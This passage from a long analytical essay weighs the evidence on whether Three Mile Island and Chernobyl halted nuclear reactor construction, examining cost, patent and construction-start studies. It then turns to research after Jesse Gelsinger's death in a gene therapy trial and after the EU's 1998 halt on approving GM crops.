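| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The blend and the United States had nearly the same number of reactors in 1980 only because the blend had been catching up. It gained 67 reactors over the 1970s, while the United States gained 41. The near match is therefore weak evidence that the blend is a good stand-in for America. At those rates, the blend would have overtaken the United States in the 1980s with or without the accident.

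The choice of countries also makes a large gap more likely. Poberejsky and Gex argue that Belgium, Spain and Sweden should be left out of the blend because they too restricted nuclear power, and the accident may have influenced them. This is sound practice, but it also removes countries that may have cut back because of high costs or weak demand, which are the explanations the comparison needs to test. Poberejsky and Gex single out France, Japan and the Soviet Union as good comparisons, and all three kept building. A comparison with countries chosen because they kept building will almost always suggest that America would have kept building too without the accident.

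Finally, the totals are too high for an ordinary synthetic control, in which the weights add up to one and the blend can't exceed its largest member. No country except the United States had anything like 116 reactors in 1980, and none has ever had 284. The weights must therefore add up to well over one, so the estimate scales up the growth of smaller programmes to American size. France's state-owned utility could build dozens of reactors to replace imported oil, but it doesn't follow that demand from more than a hundred American companies would have grown in proportion.

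The estimate shows that other countries kept building reactors after 1979, so nuclear technology was still viable. But it is much too weak to show that the accident kept the United States from building 200 reactors.

### Patents, research budgets and bigger reactors

The claim about lost research rests mainly on one class of patents, for obtaining energy from radioactive sources. Before the accident, patent offices around the world issued about 250 of these a year. In 1980 the number fell to around 30, and it stayed under 50 for the next 20 years. Poberejsky and Gex combined data on other classes of nuclear patents to estimate what would have happened without the accident, and concluded that about 350 patents are missing worldwide.

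The class is a poor measure of power-reactor research. It covers ways of getting energy from radioactive material other than reactors, such as batteries that run on decaying isotopes. Nuclear reactors and nuclear power plants have their own patent classes, and neither fell by a comparable amount. It is hard to see why an accident at a power station would end work on these other methods while leaving reactor patents largely unaffected.

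The fall is also suspiciously fast. It happened across many countries within about a year, but research projects and patent applications usually take longer than that. A change in how offices classified patents could produce the same pattern. Poberejsky and Gex say they can't rule out that several countries registered the same inventions, in which case the agreement between countries would be weaker evidence than it seems. Their comparison classes aren't independent of the accident either, since patents on radiation protection nearly tripled around that time.

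American public spending on nuclear research peaked in 1979 at nearly $6 billion in 2022 prices and had fallen to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s. Research funding for light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type, fell from $2.5 billion to under $60 million within five years. The fusion budget fell by three-quarters even though the accident had no bearing on whether fusion was safe, which suggests that much of the decline came from a general loss of interest in energy research. But fission research fell by more than 99%, to about $30 million, and the accident may well account for part of the difference. American universities awarded about 104 doctorates a year in nuclear engineering from 1975 to 1999, with little change.

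The claim that reactors would now be three times as powerful is based on the patent estimate. Poberejsky and Gex compared 65 years of patents with the average size of the reactors begun each year, and found that each extra patent for obtaining energy was associated with nearly 7 more megawatts. Adding the missing patents, they calculated that a new reactor in 2020 would have produced about 4,200 megawatts instead of 1,200.

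Reactor sizes and these patents both rose until the late 1970s and then stalled, so a calculation of this kind will link them even if neither affected the other. Poberejsky and Gex concede that their work does not address the causal effect of patents on reactor size. Reactors had been growing by about 10% a year. Another 40 years at that rate would have led to 45-gigawatt reactors, so growth had to slow at some point.

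Growth in reactor size slowed in every major nuclear country, including France and Japan, where builders still had customers and could have sold them larger reactors. Koomey's explanation is that the industry assumed in the late 1960s and early 1970s that bigger reactors would keep getting cheaper per unit of power, and this turned out to be wrong.

### How an accident becomes a cost

After the accident, the NRC required changes to fire protection, piping, backup water supplies, control rooms, staffing and training. Many of these were backfits, safety changes that a regulator requires at a plant already built or under construction. A backfit costs more than the same feature in a new design because workers may have to tear out finished work while other crews wait. American builders were especially exposed to these costs because many had started construction with as little as 10% of the design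 complete.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a government cost model of a well-run American plant that entered service in 1987, cost $1,456 million before interest and took six years to build. To see how a new rule can raise the cost, suppose the owner spends that money evenly, borrows all of it at 10% a year, and is halfway through when the rule arrives. The owner halts work for a year, spends $100 million replacing finished work and pays $60 million to keep the site staffed. The interest rate and the costs of the rule are illustrative.

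| $ million | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Debt after three years | 840 | 840 |
| Interest during the halt | – | 84 |
| Replacing finished work | – | 100 |
| Keeping the site staffed | – | 60 |
| Debt when the second half begins | 840 | 1,084 |
| The same debt three years later, with interest | 1,118 | 1,443 |
| Second half of the work, with interest | 840 | 840 |
| Total cost | 1,958 | 2,283 |

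The owner spends an extra $160 million, but the final bill rises by $325 million, or 17%, because interest builds up on everything borrowed before and during the halt. The halt would have cost little if the rule had arrived in the first month, when the owner owed almost nothing.

Actual construction times fit this pattern. By Koomey's figures, the fastest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years. Times rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and fell for later ones. Koomey tentatively suggests that the new rules came in at the worst stage for plants begun in 1973 and 1974, when too much had already been built to change easily.

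Regulators had been issuing new rules for years before the accident. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The guides often applied to plants already under construction.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on the accident and costs, with figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. It compares overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

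The accident can't have caused all of that difference, because costs were already rising quickly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors begun in or after 1967 and finished before the accident. Most of the reactors finished later had also been started later, so they would have cost more than the earlier group even if costs had only kept rising at the same rate.

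In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object to leaving interest out of construction costs and accuse Lovering and her co-authors of choosing their data selectively, particularly on France. Interest matters to whether nuclear power was affordable, but including it does little to weaken the case for blaming the accident, because the plants finished after 1979 took longest to build and would look even more expensive.

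*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a 2024 Breakthrough Institute essay that shares an author with the paper, returns to the argument. The institute supports nuclear power and wants lighter regulation. The essay disputes the common argument that regulation can't be to blame because costs rose before Three Mile Island. It says costs jumped twice, each time after new rules. The first jump followed a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which forced regulators to study reactors' environmental effects much more thoroughly. Licensing stopped for two years, and reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more.

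This is good evidence against the view that regulation was harmless, but it weakens the case that the accident was the turning point. If a court decision and a few years of new guides could raise costs so much in the early 1970s, regulation was already growing before the accident and would probably have kept growing without it.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tracked the cost of one standard Westinghouse design from 1976 to 1987 across 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, far more than the reactor equipment. The government database used in the study attributed the increase to interrelated causes, including the spread of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and poor morale.

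They also found that the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell steeply between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests the accident played a part, but construction workers interviewed said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews getting in each other's way. All of these problems can result from bad management as well as from new rules that force late changes to the plans.

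Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the cost of containment buildings between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety-related interference with construction. The containment building is the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and its direct costs made up only 3–4% of the total cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% is not regulation's share of the overall rise in nuclear costs. Most of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design. Safety concerns influenced that design too, but the 30% doesn't include that influence.

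In a study first posted in January 2026, Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame among the companies and agencies involved. They compared the well-run plant described above with a typical plant of the same year, which cost $2.529 billion before interest and took 98 months. With interest at 4%, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more than the well-run one. They attribute 41% of that difference to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. They also attribute 13% of the delay to the regulator.

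These shares of the overrun depend heavily on the assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues assumed a level of competence for the designers and builders, then attributed the remaining rework to the regulator. When they assumed that subcontractors were less competent, the subcontractors' share rose from 26% to 38%.

The choice of plants is a bigger limitation for judging the effect of Three Mile Island. Both plants entered service in 1987, so both had to meet the rules that followed the accident, and the comparison doesn't capture any cost those rules added to both. The 22% therefore measures how much regulation contributed to the gap between a well-run plant and a typical one, and the full cost of the new rules could be much higher.

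### Plants already under construction

There is good evidence that the accident harmed the plants under construction in 1979. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences, required expensive changes and slowed work on plants whose owners were paying interest on large debts. The fall in productivity between 1979 and 1980 and the long delays at plants begun in 1973 and 1974 fit this account. Without the accident, costs would still have risen, but probably more slowly.

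It is harder to say how many cancellations the accident caused. Utilities cancelled 42 of the 94 reactors under construction, so it caused at most 42 in that group. Counting reactors of all kinds, utilities cancelled nine a year in 1974–78. At that rate they would have cancelled 27 in 1980–82, but they cancelled 40, or 13 more. High interest rates probably caused some of those 13, so the accident's share may have been smaller. But by 1980 utilities had no reactors left that existed only on paper, so without the accident they might have cancelled fewer than nine a year, which would make its share larger.

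The halt in permits also kept some reactors from reaching construction. Of the 40 cancelled in 1980–82, 16 had applied for construction permits but not received them. Some of their owners might have gone ahead if the NRC had approved them promptly, though with demand so weak, many were probably glad of a reason to stop.

### Future orders

Hultman and Koomey have a much stronger case on new orders than the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, which attributes the end of American nuclear construction to the delays and costs that followed the accident. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors by 1975. They ordered only 13 from 1975 to 1978 and later cancelled all of them.

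The accident is unlikely to have prevented a recovery in reactor orders in the early 1980s, when utilities had far more capacity than they needed. In 1982 the Energy Information Administration projected that new nuclear plants opening in 1995 would be clearly cheaper than coal in only two regions, New England and the South Atlantic. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in the mid-1980s that nuclear power was "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

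A law passed in 1978, the year before the accident, had also begun to open the market to independent power companies. Utilities had been able to charge their customers for expensive mistakes, but private investors in these companies had to bear the risk. Output from generators not owned by utilities rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Koomey quotes Peter Bradford, a former member of the NRC, who attributes the end of nuclear construction to this change.

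The accident may have had a greater effect later, once the surplus had shrunk. Using data up to the end of 1988, the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, linked the lack of new orders to rising costs and strong public opposition. The accident had made both worse. Without it, a few utilities with growing demand might have ordered reactors in the late 1980s or the 1990s, but they would still have faced high costs, long construction times and competition from independent generators. The number of orders lost was probably much closer to zero than to 200.

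## Chernobyl and the worldwide slowdown in reactor building, 1986–2010

American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978, but in the mid-1980s other countries were still finishing them quickly. Of the 363 reactors operating worldwide in 1985, 33 had come on line that year. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In 1996, construction began on only three reactors, two in China and one in Japan, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Status in 1996* (1997).

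### The accident

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms with neutrons, which do this more effectively when slowed down. In most Western reactors the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so if the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The Chernobyl reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK, used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled, the reaction sped up.

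Csereklyei traces the RBMK design used at Chernobyl partly to the Soviet military, which wanted reactors that operators could refuel without shutting them down, so that it could extract plutonium for weapons. RBMKs were also very tall, and a concrete containment building would have doubled the cost, so Chernobyl did not have a proper one.

The accident happened during a safety test. The plant's diesel generators took 30 to 50 seconds to start after a power cut, and engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could run the cooling pumps until then as it spun down. Kyiv needed electricity that day, so the crew held the reactor at half power until late in the evening. This let xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, build up in the core. When the crew lowered the power for the test, it fell to about 1% of normal. They should have shut the reactor down, but they pulled out nearly all the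 control rods, which absorb neutrons, and bypassed the automatic shutdown signals.

When the test began, the water boiled and the power surged. The crew pressed the emergency button to send the rods back in, but the rods' graphite ends briefly made the reaction stronger. Soviet engineers had known about this flaw since 1983. Two explosions blew fuel out of the core, and graphite in the reactor burned for ten days.

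Csereklyei reports that the explosions at Chernobyl killed two people and that very high doses of radiation killed 56. The World Health Organization expected radiation to kill about 2,200 of the 200,000 men who cleaned up after the accident. More than 300,000 people had to leave their homes.

Fallout also reached much of Europe. According to Makarin and colleagues, Britain banned products from nearly 10,000 farms with more than 4 million sheep, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%. Most Western reactors could not have failed in the same way, but this seems to have reassured few people.

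### Reactors in operation

Makarin and colleagues make the largest claim for Chernobyl's effect, in a preliminary paper of July 2024. For each of 34 countries that have had nuclear power, they calculate how much the number of operating reactors rose or fell each year. They then estimate

growth = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + controls + a constant for each country + error.

The number β is the average change in yearly growth after the accident. It is estimated with different controls, and separately for the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985.

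| Change in yearly growth, reactors per country | No controls | Controlling for income per head | Controlling for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

In 1985 the democracies had 294 reactors, or nearly 20 each, after about 30 years of building. That is roughly 0.7 a year per country, so a drop of 0.7 means that growth stopped. The drops of 1.0 and 1.2 are larger than the earlier average growth, which is possible only because the controls rest on the assumption that growth would have sped up as countries became richer or as earlier trends continued.

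The equation also can't separate Chernobyl's effect from those of other changes around the same time. Oil became much cheaper in the mid-1980s, electricity demand was growing more slowly than in the 1960s, and the Soviet economy collapsed a few years later. All of these count towards β. The comparison with less democratic countries helps a little, but those 19 countries had only 69 reactors between them in 1985, so they had much less growth to lose.

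Fewer reactors were due to open from the mid-1980s onwards even without the Chernobyl accident, because reactors take years to build and construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. Every American reactor that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered by 1973.

The IAEA's figures also make the slowdown look less sudden. The number of operating reactors worldwide rose from 363 in 1985 to 442 in 1996, an average of seven a year in the decade after Chernobyl. The total then stopped growing, and it was 441 at the end of 2015, according to the IAEA's *Ten New Nuclear Power Reactors Connected to Grid in 2015* (2016).

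Chernobyl could still have lowered the reactor count immediately by delaying plants that were nearly finished. Qian found longer construction delays in democracies, so Chernobyl may have caused some of the 1986 drop. But delays only postpone reactors, so Chernobyl could explain a twenty-year stall only if it stopped countries from starting new ones.

Makarin and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier growth in American reactor building and estimate that Chernobyl prevented 173 reactors in the United States. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that Three Mile Island prevented about 200. These must be mostly the same reactors, because adding both figures to the existing fleet would give the country nearly five times as many reactors as it has. Both groups assume that the boom would otherwise have continued, but they attribute its end to different accidents.

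### Construction starts

Construction starts are a better test of Chernobyl's effect. According to the University of Texas (2014), the IAEA dates a start from the completion of the reactor's concrete base, by which time the project has got through planning. The same source shows that starts clearly stagnated after 1986, so the slowdown reflected more than the completion of earlier projects.

Csereklyei modeled how much nuclear generating capacity each country began building each year, controlling for its energy use and the capacity it had begun the year before. She found a lasting worldwide drop from 1986. When she also allowed for a steady downward trend, the estimated drop shrank by about a third but remained.

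Csereklyei is too precise when she interprets her main estimate as meaning that 82% more capacity would have been under construction each year without Chernobyl. Most countries start no reactors in most years, and because zero has no logarithm, she added one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms. Going from no reactors to one 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore counts as a thousandfold increase, while going from one to two counts as a doubling. Her model mainly measures whether a country started any reactors, so it is better evidence that Chernobyl had an effect than of how big the effect was.

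Csereklyei also let the length of each accident's effect vary by country. To find the best lengths, she ran 30,504 versions of the model per country and kept the one that fitted best. With that many attempts, some will fit well by chance. In the best-fitting model for China, the small 1969 accident at Lucens, Switzerland, holds back Chinese reactors until 2004, a result she herself considers unlikely.

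The effects of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are hard to separate in Finland. The country did not start building any reactors between the 1970s and 2005, and both accidents happened during that gap. The model attributes the gap to Three Mile Island, which came first, even though Finnish opinion turned sharply against nuclear power after Chernobyl.

Csereklyei roughly estimates that the Chernobyl effect ended in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea. In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, it lasted until the data end in 2009. France may not belong on this list, because by the mid-1980s it already got 65–70% of its electricity from nuclear power and sometimes had to reduce its reactors' output. Csereklyei found no clear relationship between how long the effect lasted in a country and how far its capital was from Chernobyl.

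### Why the studies disagree about Three Mile Island

Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island greatly reduced construction starts in the United States but had no effect worldwide. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Splitting Atoms* that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both made countries less likely to build reactors. According to his abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Working Paper*, the effect was especially strong in democracies and in countries that had not already invested in nuclear power.

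The choice of countries probably explains part of the difference. Fuhrmann studied whether each of 123 countries began building a reactor between 1965 and 2000, and most of those countries had never had one. Nearly all of Csereklyei's 31 countries had already built reactors or would later do so. If Three Mile Island mainly discouraged countries from building their first reactor, her data would miss most of its effect.

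Her data also leave out reactors that builders abandoned after Three Mile Island, because the records were poor. Construction on those reactors had begun before the accident, so omitting them understates the number of starts before 1979 and the size of the later drop. But starts had been falling since 1977, and a model that only compares the years before and after 1979 may count that decline as an effect of the accident.

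*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) examined when 79 countries connected their first sizable reactor between 1950 and 2018 and, contrary to Fuhrmann, found that accidents played only a minor role. Countries were more likely to get a reactor if they had large economies, fast-growing electricity demand, few energy exports and good relations with a supplier such as the United States or the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s, most countries that met these conditions already had reactors. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first sizable reactor between 1990 and 2010.

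This is a plausible reason for the lack of newcomers, but the test is biased against the accident explanation. Brutschin and colleagues count an accident's effect only in the year it happened and the two years after. If a government gave up plans for a reactor in 1987 because of Chernobyl, that reactor would otherwise have been connected to the grid in about 1995, long after that period ended. They also ran a version using construction starts, which reduces the problem, but two years is still a short time to measure the effect of an accident that may have changed policy for decades.

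### How fossil-fuel interests used the accident

Makarin and colleagues argue that coal, oil and gas interests helped turn fear of Chernobyl into policy. They compared the political donations of 381 American fossil-fuel firms with those of other donors from 1979 to 2014. Relative to the others, the fossil-fuel firms' donations rose by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle and stayed about 50% higher over the next decade.

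These percentages are less reliable than they look, because about 80% of firms gave nothing in a typical cycle and the estimates depend on how the calculation treats those zeros. The share of fossil-fuel firms that donated rose by about four percentage points, but Makarin and colleagues found no clear increase in the amount given among firms that did donate. Oil producers had another reason to seek support in Congress in 1986, since Saudi Arabia had roughly tripled its output and prices had collapsed.

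The evidence on votes is stronger because it follows the same politicians over time. Members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were less likely to vote against nuclear power before Chernobyl and more likely to do so afterwards. The change was greatest on close votes and on the 37 bills the researchers judged most important.

Some of this depends on how the bills were classified. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, a proposal for permanent waste stores, is given as an example of an anti-nuclear bill. It could as easily have helped the industry, since California, for instance, had banned new plants until the federal government dealt with the waste. It is also unclear which American reactors the later votes could have stopped, as utilities were not ordering any.

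Makarin and colleagues compared newspaper coverage in the six months before and after the accident. Newspapers that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising, relative to advertising from other large companies, increased their anti-nuclear articles by about 20% more. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements after Chernobyl. Publishers may have wanted to please existing advertisers, but newspapers with many fossil-fuel advertisements may also have had readers who worked in oil or coal.

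In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). The Conservative government had defeated a long miners' strike in 1985 and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by mining unions each gave about 1.5 more anti-nuclear speeches a year than expected based on other MPs' speeches. They did not talk more about health or clean air, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase in anti-nuclear speeches, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

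Chernobyl explains the timing less well. The miners' MPs spoke much like other MPs in the months after the accident and began to differ only in 1987. Only 10% of the anti-nuclear speeches in the data mentioned Chernobyl, while 43% mentioned coal. In March 1987 the government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, which gave these MPs a specific project to oppose. The approval also suggests that their speeches had little effect.

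Makarin and colleagues make a good case that fossil-fuel interests took advantage of Chernobyl, but they have much less evidence that this reduced the number of reactors.

### The estimate of 318 million lost life years

Makarin and colleagues also estimate how much life the slowdown cost through air pollution. They first calculate the number of missing reactors:

0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389.

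One study used satellite measurements of haze and found that the air in the nearest city became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened. Converting the change in haze into fine-particle pollution, and then into life expectancy, gives about 816,000 life years saved per plant. For the 389 plants that were not built, that amounts to roughly 318 million life years lost worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

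The main weakness is the estimate of how many reactors were never built because of Chernobyl. It assumes that the accident caused the whole slowdown and that the earlier growth would otherwise have continued for 38 years, which would have given the world nearly twice as many reactors as it has.

The calculation also seems to confuse plants with reactors. The pollution estimate measures the effect of opening a plant, which often has several reactors, but the 389 are individual reactors. If a typical plant has two, the total could be about twice as high as it should be, even if all 389 are really missing.

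Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure literally. Their satellite data begin in 2001, and a reactor built in 1990 might have replaced more or less coal than one built later. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns that might have happened at the extra reactors. But they found that the slowdown left democracies relying on older reactors, which tend to have more accidents.

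Their basic point is still sound. Where a country burned coal because it had cancelled a reactor, people breathed dirtier air, which could easily have killed more of them than Chernobyl did. The evidence is too weak to estimate how many died this way.

### Italy, Sweden and the countries that kept building

Italy is the clearest case of a country that gave up nuclear power because of Chernobyl. In a referendum in November 1987, large majorities voted against the industry on narrow questions, such as whether to abolish the government's power to choose a plant site when local authorities would not. Politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power altogether and closed the last plants by 1990. The present government is trying to reverse that decision.

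Csereklyei attributes the closure of all four Italian plants to the referendum, but one of them, Garigliano, had already closed permanently in 1982. Italy therefore lost three working plants to the referendum, along with any it would have built later.

Sweden had held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament then set 2010 as the deadline. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, cited by Csereklyei, concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident. He thinks party leaders were mainly pursuing short-term political advantage. After the vote, the government allowed new plants to load fuel and let the construction of others continue, which supports his view.

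When Chernobyl exploded, Sweden already had a phase-out law and a worried public, and it then received some of the heaviest fallout in Western Europe. The government still did not bring forward its deadline of 2010 for closing all the country's reactors, and most of them were running at the end of that year.

Opponents of nuclear power sometimes succeeded without an accident. In 1978, before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted in a referendum not to open a completed plant. In 1977, about 200,000 people protested against the Lemóniz plant near Bilbao in Spain, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. Some of the European projects abandoned after 1986 would probably have been stopped even without Chernobyl.

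Japan and South Korea kept building reactors at a good pace. Both import most of their energy and can't easily get gas or electricity from their neighbours, so giving up nuclear power would have been harder for them than it was for Italy. Csereklyei found no drop in Japanese construction starts after Chernobyl and found that, in general, dependence on imported energy encouraged countries to build reactors.

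The accident did not close the rest of the Chernobyl plant, whose last reactor ran until 2000. Csereklyei wrote in 2013 that Ukraine had started no new reactors since the accident and that Russia had waited until 2006. Although the accident frightened people in the region most, few countries in the former Eastern Bloc would have needed new reactors in the 1990s even without it, because energy use across the bloc peaked around 1990 and then fell back to the level of the 1970s.

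## Gene therapy and modified crops: when use stopped, did research continue? 1998–2026

American reactor orders and nuclear research budgets both collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, so it is hard to tell whether the research shrank because the market had gone. Gene therapy and genetically modified (GM) crops give clearer evidence. Gene therapy treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. A volunteer died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, before any product was on sale. GM crops are plants to which scientists have added genes. They were already on the market when the European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998, although no accident with them had harmed anyone.

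### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. According to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*, medication controlled it well enough for him to live a normal life, and he volunteered to help others with the disease.

The University of Pennsylvania trial used an altered adenovirus as its vector, the carrier that takes a new gene into cells. Researchers gave each of 18 patients one of six doses through an artery to the liver, and Gelsinger was in the group that got the highest. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died of organ failure four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests.

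The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the trial and suspended the university institute's other gene therapy trials. According to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*, the researchers had failed to report important safety information, enrolled ineligible patients and changed the protocol before getting the ethics board's approval.

A second setback came from France, where doctors were treating children born without a working immune system. They removed blood stem cells, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells to the child. The treatment worked, but one child developed a condition like leukaemia in August 2002, and the FDA learned of another in January 2003. Retroviruses insert the gene they carry into the cell's own DNA, and in these cases they had inserted it at a gene called LMO2, which can cause cancer. Five patients in trials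 of this kind eventually developed leukaemia, and one died of it.

In January 2003, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, but it eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The full ban therefore covered one technique and lasted about three months.

### Gene therapy trials after 1999

Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted new gene therapy trials worldwide. The number peaked at 117 in 1999, reached 120 in 2008, dipped between 2009 and 2012, and rose to 163 in 2015. They attribute the dips to reports of harmful side effects.

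BBLSA (2021), a consultancy, describes a "precipitous drop" in trials after Gelsinger's death. Hanna and her co-authors do not give a figure for every year, but their totals rule out a collapse. Researchers began 1,814 trials from 1989 to 2011. Even if every year from 1989 to 1999 had matched the 1999 peak, 527 trials would be left for 2000 to 2011, or about 44 a year. The real average must have been much higher, because the field began with a single trial in 1989.

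Companies were more easily discouraged than universities. BBLSA reports that the founding of gene therapy companies stalled, while academic scientists made the advances that later revived gene therapy. They turned to adeno-associated viruses and developed safer lentiviruses. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes how enthusiasm for using adenoviruses in the liver faded after Gelsinger's death, but researchers later removed all the viral genes, which made the vector less toxic and left more room for useful DNA.

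In 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger died, the European Union approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. The United States approved its first, a modified virus for treating melanoma called Imlygic, in 2015, and its first for an inherited disease in 2017. By then, European regulators had also approved Strimvelis, which uses a retrovirus to add a gene to blood stem cells, the technique the FDA had paused in 2003.

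Investment returned quickly once the technology worked. *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled* (Ledley, McNamee and colleagues, 2013) put total investment in gene therapy companies since the 1980s at over $4.3 billion. BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015) reported almost $6 billion of investment in 18 months. Most of the experts BioCentury polled said better vectors had prepared the way, though some gave more credit to excitement over gene editing and engineered immune cells.

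The death probably did not delay the first approvals by anything like 13 years, because gene therapy was a long way from working in 1999. In Gelsinger's trial, the virus got its gene into only about 1% of liver cells, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, although the same approach had worked well in mice. Ledley and colleagues count more than 35,000 papers and 16,000 US patents, and find that the field matured steadily. They suggest that commercialisation stalled because investors had backed methods that were still too new. The field probably lost some private money and several years of growth in trials because of the death, but none of these studies estimates how much sooner a product would have arrived without it.

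In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, where Gelsinger died, used gene editing to treat a baby called KJ, whose disorder, like Gelsinger's, caused ammonia to build up. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place instead of adding a whole gene. According to a newsletter post by nehalslearnings, *What's going on with gene therapies?*, KJ could soon tolerate more protein and needed fewer drugs, and he went home on 3 June.

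### Europe's halt on modified crops

In October 1998 the EU granted its last approval for planting a GM crop before the European halt, which no law imposed. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new approvals until Europe had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes the strictness of the eventual rules to lobbying by environmental groups and to public distrust after a series of food scares.

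The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on approvals of modified crops at the World Trade Organization in 2003. A panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that bans in six member states lacked adequate risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

The general halt had already ended in 2004, but winning the case did little for growers of GM crops. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) lists only two crops that the EU has authorised for cultivation since 1998: an insect-resistant maize and a potato no longer on sale. France banned GM maize in 2014. A 2015 law then let member states ban even approved crops, and Germany and Italy did so.

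The stall in GM crops was regional. Farmers worldwide planted 58.7 million hectares of them in 2002 and 189.8 million in 2017. Europe has authorised over 60 GM crops for import as food or animal feed, so many European farmers can buy imported GM crops that they can't grow themselves.

### European field trials

Developers must test a GM plant outdoors before they can sell it. They notified the EU of 264 such trials in 1997 but 56 in 2002, according to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). In the United States, regulators cleared a record 1,141 trials in 2002. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because American developers had to file again every year, while one European notification could cover several years. But Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found that this difference in filing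 rules could not explain why the trends differed, and attributed the European drop mainly to the halt.

European notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, after approvals had resumed. Thirty-one of those came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, so the older members had recovered only to about 80. The mix of applicants changed too:

| Share of EU field trial notifications | 1991–2001 | 2002–03 | 2007 |
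|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 65% | About 35% | Almost 80% |
| Research institutes and universities | 16% | About 50% | 15% |

Large companies left and returned depending on whether they could expect approvals. Notifications fell again from 2010, and Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) reports that developers now apply for very few trials of conventional GM plants in the EU. France's last trial was in 2013 and Germany's in 2017. Testbiotech campaigns against genetic engineering, but its figures come mainly from official databases.

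A drop in field trials overstates the loss of research, because companies run many of them to gather the safety data regulators require. A company that gives up on selling a crop has no reason to collect that data, even if its scientists are still working on the plant indoors. Ricroch and colleagues found 11 countries that did laboratory research on genetically modified plants but ran no field trials.

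Some companies did cancel research, however. In one survey, two-thirds of large agricultural companies had cancelled at least one GM project, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a 2003 news article reposted by GMWatch.

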